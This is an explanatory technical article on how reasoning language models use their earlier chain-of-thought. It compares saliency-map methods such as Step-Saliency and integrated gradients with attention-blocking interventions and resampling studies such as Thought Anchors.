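# Attention interventions for preserving chain-of-thought context in reasoning models, compared with saliency analyses

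## How later tokens read earlier reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long chain of thought, the intermediate working of a problem, before it gives an answer. The model can normally draw on everything it has written so far, but it may make little use of the earlier text. Researchers use saliency analyses to estimate how much each earlier piece of text mattered to a later prediction. They use attention interventions to change the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier text, either to test the model or to help it keep using its earlier reasoning. Both methods concern the attention layers of the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models.

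### Attention, one head at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generates them one at a time. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

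Much of the work in a layer concerns one token's vector on its own. Attention heads, of which each layer has many, do the rest: they move information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. For each token the head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them short vectors. To find out how much token *i* should take from an earlier token *j*, it multiplies the query of *i* by the key of *j* and divides by the square root of the vectors' length *d*. The result is the attention logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into attention weights:

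$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{z_{im}}}$$

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream of token *i*. The queries and keys therefore determine how much the head copies from each token's value vector, which holds the information to be copied. The condition *m* ≤ *i* is the causal mask, which stops a token from using information from later tokens.

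Because of the mask, an early token's keys and values never change once the model has computed them. The model stores them in the KV cache and compares each new token's queries with the stored keys. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream as a highway running vertically through the layers, and attention as one running horizontally across positions. When the model generates a token in the final answer, it can access what it wrote a thousand tokens earlier only through the stored keys and values.

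A small example shows how the softmax behaves. Suppose a head has four earlier tokens to draw on: the start token that opens every input, then "hours", "4" and "so". (The weight that the current token gives to itself is left out.)

| Earlier token | Logit | Weight | Weight after adding 2 to the logit of "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 3 | 0.644 | 0.534 |
| "hours" | 1 | 0.087 | 0.072 |
| "4" | 0 | 0.032 | 0.197 |
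| "so" | 2 | 0.237 | 0.197 |

Adding 2 to one logit multiplies that token's exponential by e², about 7.4. Its weight rises only sixfold because the denominator also grows, and every other token loses 17 percent of its weight. Any method that changes logits can raise one token's weight only by taking weight from the others.

### From step 3 to the answer

*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides a reasoning model's sequence into three parts, in order: the question, a thinking segment of many steps, and a summary that states the answer. The summary draws on the thinking. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the thinking segment with a single sentence announcing that the thinking was finished. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell by roughly 10 points for three small open-weight models distilled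 from DeepSeek's R1 (trained on its outputs) and by about 5 points for the full R1.

That result concerns the thinking segment as a whole. Information from a single step can reach the answer by more than one route. Suppose step 3 of a solution establishes that a train needs 4 hours, and the summary has to use this number. On the direct route, an attention head at a summary token attends to the tokens of step 3 and copies from their values. On the indirect route, a token in step 5 attends to step 3 and adds the information to its own residual stream, and the summary token then attends to step 5. Step 5 may also write "4 hours" again, which carries the number forward as text. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Don't Take Things Out of Context* about worked examples in a prompt, which can affect the final answer indirectly by shaping the reasoning that leads to it.

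Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, put the two routes into one formula. They bound how far a small change in token *i* at the input can move the vector of token *j* after *L* layers:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

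Here *C* limits how strongly any layer can amplify a change, and each *ā* is an attention weight summed over heads, with an extra term where a token keeps its own content through the residual stream. The sum runs over every path through intermediate tokens. For example, suppose a model has two layers with one head each, and each reasoning step is a single token. If the answer's attention weight on step 3 is 0.02 in both layers, the direct route contributes about 0.04 to the sum. If step 5's weight on step 3 is 0.6 in the first layer, and the answer's weight on step 5 is 0.5 in the second, the route through step 5 contributes 0.30. The answer's direct attention to step 3 would therefore miss most of the connection. The formula is only an upper limit, and it leaves out how a change in one token shifts the attention weights themselves. It also treats the written text as fixed.

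### Three reasons for a weak link

The direct link between the answer and step 3 can be weak for three reasons, and only one is a fault in how the model uses its context.

Long traces use a lot of memory, so some systems delete the keys and values of earlier text. In *HybridThinker* (2026), a finished step remains visible for only a few more steps, and after that the model can reach its content only through special memory tokens that hold a compressed version. *AbridgeKV* (2026) tested a similar system and found that content can survive the deletion of its text. It planted a sentence with a random four-digit value in the model's own solutions to problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, let the system compress that block, and asked for the value several blocks later. Recall did not decline between one compression and eight, but it dropped to zero when the compressed rows for the block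 were removed. The paper also examined cases with no planted value, where the next block reused a number from the compressed one. The model gave the number's later digits a probability of 0.99 with the rows in place and about 0.69 without them, presumably because it could still guess the digits or reconstruct them from other text.

Later tokens may also give almost no weight to earlier reasoning that is still in the context and whose content appears nowhere else. If that content would have helped, this is under-use, which interventions on a model's own reasoning aim to repair.

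In the remaining case, the text gets little weight because later tokens already carry what it contained. Lan, Dai and Li (2026) report this pattern in *CRISP* for the 7-billion-parameter R1 distilled model. In its deep layers, the answer attends mostly to the marker that closes the thinking segment, while direct attention to the reasoning fades. They conclude that the model compresses its reasoning into the state of that one token. To check this, they removed the reasoning steps the marker attended to most, which made the model much worse at predicting the correct answer text. Removing the least attended steps had little effect.

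Zhang and colleagues studied the same 7B model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the answer tokens attend substantially to the reasoning and very little to the closing marker, which they interpret as a mere divider. Averaging may explain part of the conflict, since Zhang and colleagues pooled all layers and heads, whereas Lan and colleagues analyzed each layer separately and used easier problems. The removal test does not settle the disagreement, because deleting a step blocks both its direct route to the answer and any route through the marker. The test shows that the marker's attention ranks the steps sensibly, but not that the answer gets its information through the marker.

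Cleaner evidence for copying comes from models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), one such model gave 39.6 percent of its first-layer attention to the last thought and 17.0 percent to all the earlier ones. The experiments overwrote early thoughts with noise, then either restored the original last thought just before the prediction or let the damage spread. The model could regenerate the rest of the chain from one clean thought, but destroying that thought broke the chain. Early thoughts can therefore be necessary for building the last one yet get little attention when the model answers. A model that reasons in text may well work differently, since its earlier words remain available to reread.

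### The attention sink

Low weights also have a cause unrelated to the reasoning. A head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still assign its weight to some tokens. In their survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how this surplus gathers on a few uninformative tokens, called attention sinks, usually the first token in the input. Barbero and colleagues found almost 80 percent of all attention on the first token in a typical prompt to Llama 405B.

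Attention weight on the first token has little effect because that token's value vector tends to be very small. In the four-token example, if the start token's value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 5, the start token contributes a vector of length 0.06 with 64 percent of the weight, while the "4" contributes one of length 0.16 with only 3 percent. Barbero and colleagues examined a real head of this kind in Gemma 7B. It fires sharply after an apostrophe and otherwise attends mostly to the first token, which leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged.

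The sum-to-one rule does seem to cause the sink. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), small models learned a task in which a head should act only at a trigger position. At all other positions, the softmax version put nearly all its attention weight on the first token. A version with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, did the task about as well with almost no weight on that token. Not every current design has a strong sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) cites a learned gate on the heads that cuts first-token attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. The R1 distilled models do have a strong sink, according to Zhang and colleagues.

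A drop in the share of attention that goes to the thinking segment may therefore only mean that some heads have gone idle. But sinks are not always idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds in image models that looked alike in attention maps. Some sinks had values less than a fifth of the normal size and served as an off switch, while others had ordinary values and passed shared information to many positions at once. The same split may not hold in reasoning models, but inferring function from an attention map is risky there too.

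### Attribution and intervention

Researchers can study what a model used through attribution, which estimates importance from the computation as it happened, or through intervention, which changes the computation and measures the effect. The simplest form of attribution uses attention weights, which can be informative in the right head. In one algebra problem, a 1.5B model wrote "C is 0" without justification and so lost the constant term, −24, from its answer. Averaged over all heads, attention at that point fell on nearby words. But when Zhang and colleagues looked at a single middle-layer head that tracks the reasoning, its attention fell on an earlier remark that the r³ term was zero and could be ignored. The model had apparently confused the two terms. Saliency scores combine each attention weight with a gradient, the rate at which the prediction would respond to a tiny change in that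 weight.

Interventions instead test how changing something inside the model affects its output. Zhang and colleagues used them because "strong attention does not guarantee functional dependence". They took pairs of near-identical problems with different answers, such as one about the sides of a pentagon and one about a hexagon, and copied the internal vector of a key reasoning token from one run into the other. This technique, activation patching, shifted the model's preference by up to about half the distance between the two answers. The effect of patching the reasoning token faded in the later layers, where patching the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect. This would be expected if attention heads in the middle layers carry the information from the reasoning token to those last tokens.

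*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls interventions the gold standard for locating what matters in a model, though it classifies them as "causal attribution", so the vocabulary is not settled. Interventions take a lot of compute. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that each component needs its own run of the model, and that a complete account of *n* interacting components needs 2ⁿ runs, which would be about 10¹⁵ for a trace of 50 steps. A gradient scores all the earlier tokens at once, but may approximate the causal effect badly. Interventions can also mislead. Ferrando and colleagues point out that zeroed or noisy vectors can push a model into states that never occur in normal use, and that later components sometimes compensate for the damage, which makes an important component look unimportant.

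Xu and colleagues, who build their own method on saliency maps, describe the attention intervention of Yan and colleagues as a way to better preserve chain-of-thought context, "complementary to saliency-based analyses". This single sentence in a literature review does not specify what context the intervention preserves, or for whom. Yan and colleagues cut off selected distracting tokens in worked examples that a user puts in the prompt, whereas Xu and colleagues are concerned with the model's own thinking. An intervention changes what later tokens receive, while a saliency map informs a researcher and leaves the model's computation unchanged. The two approaches are still connected, since Yan and colleagues found the tokens to suppress by studying saliency maps.

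Xu and colleagues concede that the causal link between their saliency patterns and their accuracy gains is "suggestive rather than formally proved". To show that an intervention had preserved step 3, we would want evidence that the step affects the answer more than it did before, and that the gain disappears when both the direct and indirect routes for its content are blocked.

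## Computing a saliency map of a reasoning trace

A saliency map contains a score for each pair of tokens in a text. The score estimates how much the prediction of the later token depended on the earlier one. For long reasoning traces, Xu and colleagues developed Step-Saliency, which averages these scores over steps (the sentences or short paragraphs of the thinking segment). This reduces a trace of many thousands of tokens to a grid that a person can read.

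The basic formula predates reasoning models. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used it to study how GPT2-XL classifies a text after a few labelled examples. *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts that contain worked reasoning. These prompts did not raise the saliency scores of the relevant words compared with ordinary examples, but the scores varied less when the question changed.

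### Scoring one link

The procedure starts with a prediction to explain. Step-Saliency takes each token of the trace in turn. For the token $x_t$ it uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

which is near zero when the model was almost sure of the token and grows as the probability falls. The target is whatever the model actually wrote, including its mistakes. Other researchers explain fewer predictions. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, scored only the point at which the model states its answer. That is cheaper, but Yan and colleagues object that a single late step can miss text that shaped the reasoning on the way there.

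Backpropagation then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each attention weight. Step-Saliency keeps one row per head, namely the weights that the predicting token gives to everything before it, and multiplies each weight by its derivative:

$$a_{tk}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial a_{tk}}$$

If the loss were linear in the weight, setting the weight to zero would change the loss by exactly minus this product. The score therefore approximates the effect of cutting one link in one head. Both factors are needed because a link with a large weight may carry nothing useful, and a large derivative has little effect when the weight is close to zero.

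The derivative also corrects for the attention sink. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial a_{tk}} = g_t \cdot v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the value vector of token *k* and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weighted sum. A start token with a tiny value vector gets a tiny derivative, however much attention it receives. The table below continues the four-token example from the previous section, with invented derivatives.

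| Earlier token | Weight | Derivative | Product | Share of saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.644 | −0.02 | −0.013 | 0.03 |
| "hours" | 0.087 | −1.0 | −0.087 | 0.20 |
| "4" | 0.032 | −9.0 | −0.288 | 0.66 |
| "so" | 0.237 | +0.2 | +0.047 | 0.11 |

The "4" has 3 percent of the attention but 66 percent of the saliency. Its product is negative because more weight on it would lower the loss. Removing the link would raise the loss by about 0.288, which would cut the probability of the next token by a quarter. The word "so" slightly hinders the prediction.

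The straight-line assumption is a weakness because removing a link is a large change. The softmax would also redistribute the link's weight to other tokens, whereas the derivative treats their weights as fixed. Only experiments can show whether the scores predict what happens when researchers block attention.

### Combining heads

Each layer has many heads, and their scores can have opposite signs. Xu and colleagues take the absolute value in each head and then average over the *H* heads of layer *ℓ*:

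$$I^{(\ell)}_{t\leftarrow k} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left| a^{(\ell,h)}_{tk}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial a^{(\ell,h)}_{tk}}\right|$$

Yan and colleagues sum over the heads first and then take the absolute value of the total. If one head contributes +0.3 and another −0.3, their formula gives 0, while the formula above gives 0.3.

Both orders are still in use. *METER* (2026), which evaluates causal reasoning, takes absolute values first, while *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) sums first. Both cite Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper on label words as their source. That paper sums first and remarks in a footnote that the other order gives "quite similar results". Its prompts were short classification tasks, so the similarity may not hold for long traces.

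The sum over heads estimates how the loss would change if the whole layer lost access to the earlier token, in which case opposing effects do cancel. The average of absolute values measures how active the heads are on that token, including activity that cancels out across heads. The sum seems better for judging how much a prediction relies on an earlier step. Xu and colleagues use absolute values because positive and negative scores could cancel when they pool tokens into steps, but summing over heads and then taking the absolute value before pooling would avoid that problem equally well. They leave signed maps, which could show one step suppressing another, to future work.

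### From tokens to steps

Next, Step-Saliency divides each row by its total:

$$\tilde s^{(\ell)}_{t\leftarrow k} = \frac{I^{(\ell)}_{t\leftarrow k}}{\sum_{k'} I^{(\ell)}_{t\leftarrow k'} + \varepsilon}$$

The constant *ε*, set to 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Each row now sums to 1, so every predicted token counts equally. Without this normalization, a few surprising tokens would dominate the map, because gradients shrink roughly in proportion to 1 − *p* as the probability *p* of the written token approaches 1. A token with probability 0.5 produces gradients about 500 times as large as one with probability 0.999.

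However, normalising gives rows in which the model had almost no choice of token, such as the one for the closing bracket of a formula, as much weight in the map as rows in which it had real alternatives. The map also shows only how influence was divided among the earlier tokens, not whether their total influence rose or fell.

To pool tokens into steps, the method first has to find the steps. It splits the text at sentence-ending punctuation, line breaks and any marker the model uses to set off its thinking, and it filters out bare numbers and table lines. When Xu and colleagues checked 100 traces by hand, this procedure had identified 99 percent of the boundaries correctly. For a later step $\Gamma_j$ with $n_j$ tokens and an earlier step $\Gamma_i$ with $n_i$ tokens, the score is the average over all pairs of tokens:

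$$M^{(\ell)}_{j\leftarrow i} = \frac{\sum_{t\in\Gamma_j,\;k\in\Gamma_i}\tilde s^{(\ell)}_{t\leftarrow k}}{n_j\,n_i}$$

Averaging suppresses noise in the token scores but loses detail. If only the "4" in a 40-token step matters, its score is averaged with those of 39 other tokens. Each step score is the share of step *j*'s saliency that falls on step *i*, divided by the number of tokens in step *i*, so the same share gives a lower score when step *i* is longer.

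Averaging *M* over all layers gives the complete Step-Saliency map. For a closer look, Xu and colleagues average over only the bottom quarter of the layers, which they call shallow, or the top quarter, which they call deep. They also define two self-intensities. With *K* thinking steps and the summary as segment *K* + 1, these are

$$I_T^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} M^{(\ell)}_{i\leftarrow i}, \qquad I_S^{(\ell)} = M^{(\ell)}_{(K+1)\leftarrow(K+1)}$$

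The thinking self-intensity $I_T$ measures how strongly the average thinking step draws on its own tokens, and $I_S$ measures the same for the summary.

### Indirect routes

Step-Saliency keeps only the predicting token's own attention row, so it misses indirect routes. In the train example, if the summary copies the 4 hours from step 5, the summary's row has a high score for step 5 and perhaps none for step 3. The map also contains a score for the link between steps 3 and 5, but that score measures how much step 3 helped to predict the wording of step 5, not how much it helped the answer. Multiplying the scores for the two links would therefore not recover the indirect route from step 3 to the summary.

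Wang and colleagues had kept more of the matrix, backpropagating from a single prediction but examining the rows of earlier tokens as well as the predicting token's row. They found that information moved in two stages. In shallow layers, it moved into the examples' label words from the text before them, and in deep layers it moved from the label words to the prediction. The predicting token's row alone would have shown only the second stage.

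Indirect routes matter more as the reasoning gets longer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a retrieval task with several key facts scattered through a long input, and traced its answers back with an existing attribution method. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of attribution that went to the reasoning rose from about 80 to over 90 percent. Of the input tokens that held the facts, 26 percent ranked in the top tenth by attribution when the model answered directly, but under 10 percent did when it reasoned first, even though it answered correctly both ways. A model can therefore have used early text fully even when the direct link from its answer to that text is weak.

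Researchers have proposed two fixes. Pan and colleagues repeat the attribution to explain the reasoning tokens that scored highly for the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, puts the direct scores in a matrix and uses the matrix's powers to add up longer paths. For example, the squared matrix covers all paths with one intermediate token.

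### What the maps showed

Xu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect traces for the same prompts and reported two patterns in the incorrect ones. Their layer-by-layer results cover three open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, the 32B R1-distilled model and QwQ-32B-Preview.

They call one pattern Shallow Lock-in. In the shallow layers of correct traces, each step keeps a visible link to the question and spreads its saliency over several earlier steps. In incorrect traces, most of the saliency falls on the current step and its neighbours, and little falls on the question and the early thinking. Thinking self-intensity in these layers is therefore higher than in correct traces, and it falls faster with depth.

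In the other pattern, Deep Decay, saliency on the thinking segment weakens faster across the deep layers in incorrect traces than in correct ones. That it weakens in correct traces too fits the finding by Lan and colleagues that direct attention to the reasoning fades in deep layers. In incorrect traces, the summary comes to draw mostly on itself and the last few thinking steps, and its self-intensity rises at an earlier layer and to a higher level. These observations overlap because each row adds up to 1, so a summary that draws more on itself must draw less on everything else.

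Work by Yuan and colleagues two years earlier supports a similar conclusion. They sampled 100 solutions by Qwen-14B to grade-school word problems, half of them correct. On average, the correct solutions had stronger links from the question to the reasoning, and from the question to the instruction that followed it (such as "Let's think step by step"). The link to the instruction peaked in shallow layers. Xiaosong Yuan co-wrote both papers, so this is not independent confirmation.

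Xu and colleagues write that the two patterns reliably separate incorrect from correct traces. They support this with curves and example maps, but don't report how often the scores would classify a new trace correctly.

Using identical prompts controls for problem difficulty, but they do not report matching traces by length, which is also a concern because wrong traces tend to be longer. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, found that incorrect solutions had more segments and tokens than correct solutions to the same problems.

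Mean pooling gives a longer thinking segment a lower score for the same total saliency. Suppose the summary puts half its saliency on the thinking segment in both a correct trace with 4,000 thinking tokens and an incorrect one with 12,000. The average score for the link is 0.000125 in the correct trace and 0.000042 in the incorrect one, so the incorrect trace would seem to show decay.

Length probably doesn't explain everything. This dilution would affect all layers alike, whereas the reported gap changes with depth, and it would not raise the summary's self-intensity. Self-intensity also depends on the length of the step itself. A thinking step with half its saliency on its own tokens has a self-intensity of 0.025 if it is 20 tokens long and 0.01 if it is 50, so Shallow Lock-in could partly reflect shorter steps. Comparing traces of similar length, or comparing total shares instead of averages,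 would help settle this.

Even a real difference could be a result of the error rather than its cause. A model that has already gone wrong may write text that depends on little beyond the previous sentence, which would make the map look local. The maps alone can't establish whether the error or the local pattern came first.

### What a map costs

Xu and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 new tokens per generation. At that length, the attention matrix of a single head has about 1.07 billion entries. The causal mask leaves nearly half of them empty, but a model with 64 layers of 40 heads has 2,560 such matrices, which would take 5.5 terabytes to store at two bytes per entry. Fast implementations of attention compute these matrices in small blocks and discard each block after use, so a saliency map requires slower code or a specially written backward pass. Working row by row saves most of the memory,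 since one token's rows across all 2,560 heads take about 170 megabytes.

Each explained token needs its own backward pass, so a complete map of a 10,000-token trace takes 10,000 passes. Adding up all the losses and running a single pass would give different scores. In every layer except the last, a change in one token's attention also affects later tokens, which draw on that token's keys and values. The derivative of the total loss would therefore combine an attention link's effect on its own token with its effects on everything written afterward. That could be a useful measure of long-range influence, but it isn't Step-Saliency. Researchers who care only about the answer can save a lot of time by explaining only the summary, which takes 300 passes for a 300-token summary.

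Because saliency requires this much computation, researchers have mostly used it to study finished traces. Yan and colleagues considered using it to choose which tokens to suppress during generation, but found that backpropagation at every step took too much computation, so they used attention weights instead. Xu and colleagues also replaced saliency with attention weights in StepFlow, the intervention they based on their saliency maps.

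Newer attribution methods need much less computation. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the original prompt and again with selected tokens masked, holding the response fixed. A single reverse pass then divides the measured change in the response's log-probability among the masked tokens. At each operation, it uses the slope between the two runs, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses the derivative at one point. The signed scores therefore add up exactly to the measured change, which attention-times-gradient scores generally don't. The method took 11.4 seconds in total for 16 examples on Qwen3-8B. Its extra memory grows linearly with length, but the arithmetic for attention still grows with the square of the length. The experiments attribute responses to words in the prompt, so they don't yet show which of the model's own steps mattered.

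In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) score reasoning steps without using gradients. They use forward passes to estimate each step's effect on the probability of later output. The number of passes grows with the number of steps rather than tokens, which greatly reduces computation for a trace with 10,000 tokens in 100 steps.

### Integrated gradients over segments

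Wang, Liu and Ren asked a narrower question than Xu and colleagues: how much does each segment of a trace contribute to predicting the correct answer? They cut the trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that begin a new paragraph, which gives longer units than sentences. They then used integrated gradients. This method starts from an uninformative baseline, here the embedding of a padding token, and moves in *J* small steps to the real input, averaging the gradient along the way:

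$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\partial F\!\left(x' + \tfrac{j}{J}(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

*F* is the model's output for the correct answer, $x_i$ is one number in a token's embedding, and $x_i'$ is its value in the baseline. Summing over the embedding gives one signed score per token. Averaging gradients along the whole path from the "no information" baseline to the actual text reduces the straight-line problem, but the points along the path are blends of padding and real words that never occur in normal use.

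For a segment *S* with *N* tokens, Wang, Liu and Ren define two measures:

$$\mathrm{Strength}(S) = \frac{\sum_n |\mathrm{IG}(o_n)|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \mathrm{Consistency}(S) = \frac{\left|\sum_n \mathrm{IG}(o_n)\right|}{\sum_n |\mathrm{IG}(o_n)|}$$

If four tokens score +0.3, −0.3, +0.2 and +0.2, the strength is 1.0/2 = 0.5 and the consistency is 0.4/1.0 = 0.4. The consistency measure keeps information about opposing effects that Step-Saliency discards. Dividing by the square root of the token count is a compromise between a total and an average. If all tokens have scores of equal magnitude, a segment four times as long gets twice the strength, whereas mean pooling would give both segments the same score.

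In traces from the 7B R1 distilled model, 30 to 40 percent of the segments carried 80 percent of the attribution, in both correct and incorrect solutions. Many of the other segments repeated earlier text or were incomplete. A second model classified 49 percent of the less important segments as incomplete, compared with 26 percent of the important ones. Low saliency may therefore mean that the text had little useful content, even in a correct solution.

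Some evidence suggests that the scores identify useful text. Wang, Liu and Ren added segments to the context one at a time and forced the model to answer after each. Segments with high strength and moderate consistency raised the chance of a correct answer the most. They also trained a 1.5B model only on the segments they had classed as important. It reached an average accuracy of 46.9 percent, against 44.8 percent after training on whole traces and 45.1 percent with randomly chosen segments. When the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token, the advantage over whole traces shrank to 0.8 percentage points.

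They chose integrated gradients partly because the method captures indirect influence, but it captures only some of it. The gradient passes from the answer through every later token that drew on step 3. But the words in those later steps are also inputs with their own scores. If the model wrote "4 hours" in step 5 because of step 3, those words get credit for what they contribute, and none of that credit passes back to step 3. Step-Saliency also treats the written text as fixed.

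Scoring a set of traces for the 817 training problems took about 7 GPU-hours, or roughly half a minute per trace. Pan and colleagues put the time for integrated gradients much higher, at over 10 hours for a single output of 5,000 tokens, because the time depends on how many predictions are explained. With 50 steps along the path, a single target takes 50 gradient evaluations, and 5,000 separate targets take 250,000.

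## Testing reliance by blocking attention

Researchers can block a later token's attention to an earlier one and run the model again to measure the effect that a saliency score only estimates. The meaning of the result depends on which attention links they block and which other paths they leave open for information to travel.

### How to cut a link

The researcher first picks two sets of tokens. The source tokens are the text to hide, such as step 3 of a solution, and the destination tokens are the ones that lose access to it. In the chosen layers and heads, the researcher sets the attention logit from every destination token to every source token to minus infinity. The softmax then gives the source no weight, and the other weights grow to fill the gap. For a set of source tokens *S*, Wei and colleagues derive the new weights:

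$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \in S \\[4pt] \dfrac{a_{ij}}{1-\sum_{k\in S} a_{ik}} & j \notin S \end{cases}$$

This is exact in the first layer where attention is blocked. In later layers, the tokens' queries, keys and values have also changed, so the model must recompute everything from there on.

In the four-token example from the earlier sections, the "4" has a weight of 0.032, and blocking it raises each of the other weights by only 3 percent. Blocking the start token, which has a weight of 0.644, multiplies the others by 2.8. The head had been copying little from the remaining tokens, and it would now copy 2.8 times as much. The attention sink should therefore be left unblocked, since blocking it disturbs the model without hiding any reasoning. *METER* describes a variant that sets the weights themselves to zero. If nothing then rescales the other weights, the head only loses the source's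 contribution.

The choice of destination matters a lot in long traces. In the train example, the summary needs the 4-hour figure from step 3, and step 5 repeats that figure.

| Tokens that lose access to step 3 | How the 4 hours can still reach the summary |
|---|---|
| The summary only | Through the internal vectors of steps 4 and 5, and through the words of step 5 |
| Every later token, with the written trace replayed | Through the words of step 5 |
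| Every later token, while the model writes a new continuation | Only if the model works out the number again from the question |

Blocking attention to step 3 only from the summary tests whether the model draws directly on that step when writing the summary. A small effect does not show that the model could reach its answer without the step. Replaying a trace means giving the model the text it already wrote and recording its predictions at each position. This takes one pass per block, and each prediction can be compared with the one at the same position in the original run. Letting the model write a new continuation tests what it would do without the step, including any recovery, but the text differs from run to run, so the test needs many samples.

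Blocking attention in all layers and heads tests whether the model needs the link, while blocking it in only some layers tests where the network reads the source. Blocking a single layer is a weak test because the other layers can still read the same text. Wei and colleagues tried a version that needed little compute, which blocked attention to each step in one layer and passed the result almost directly to the output. They evaluated rankings of steps by deleting the top-ranked steps and measuring how far the log-probability of later text fell. For an R1-distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the one-layer ranking scored 107 on grade-school problems, against 231 for a ranking based on deleting each step in turn. The lower score could be due to blocking only one layer, but it could also be due to skipping the later layers.

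Researchers can measure the effect of blocking attention as a change in accuracy, in the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, or in the whole distribution over the next token. The distribution can change a lot even when the written token stays equally likely, for example if that token keeps a probability of 0.5 while most of the remaining probability moves from one alternative to another.

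### Thought Anchors

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared blocking attention with two other ways of finding important sentences. They studied the 14B Qwen model distilled from R1 on ten problems from the MATH dataset that it solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, and kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. GPT-4o labeled each sentence by its function, such as planning, calculating or recalling a fact.

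Their first method, resampling, needs no access to the model's internals. To score a sentence $S_i$, they had the model write 100 continuations from just before it, each beginning with some replacement sentence $T_i$, and 100 from just after it. They then compared the final answers, $A'$ without the sentence and $A$ with it:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

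The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only continuations whose replacement sentence differs in meaning, because we would learn little from a paraphrase about what the original contributed. If the model is right 90 percent of the time with the sentence and 50 percent of the time with a different one, and its wrong answers are all the same, the importance is 0.51. The estimate becomes noisy when the model nearly always writes the same thing at that point, since few continuations pass the filter.

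Sentences that planned or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. An R1-distilled 8B Llama model gave similar results. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, ranked calculations highest. It gives a high score to the sentence where a result appears, even if an earlier decision made that calculation almost inevitable.

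One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20. In sentence 13, it then proposed converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling gave that sentence the highest importance in the trace. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's role, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

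Bogdan and colleagues next looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention that each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They computed the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values are far above the rest, and called the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. Kurtosis scores from one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with scores from the other half, so the heads behave fairly consistently. The top 16 heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with a mean correlation of 0.60. Randomly chosen heads reached 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

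The favored sentences were again those that planned, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern, in which the answer often attended to words associated with reflection. A sentence's position also affects its score, because later sentences share attention with more earlier text but are closer, on average, to the sentences that follow them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, though they corrected for it only by ignoring nearby sentences.

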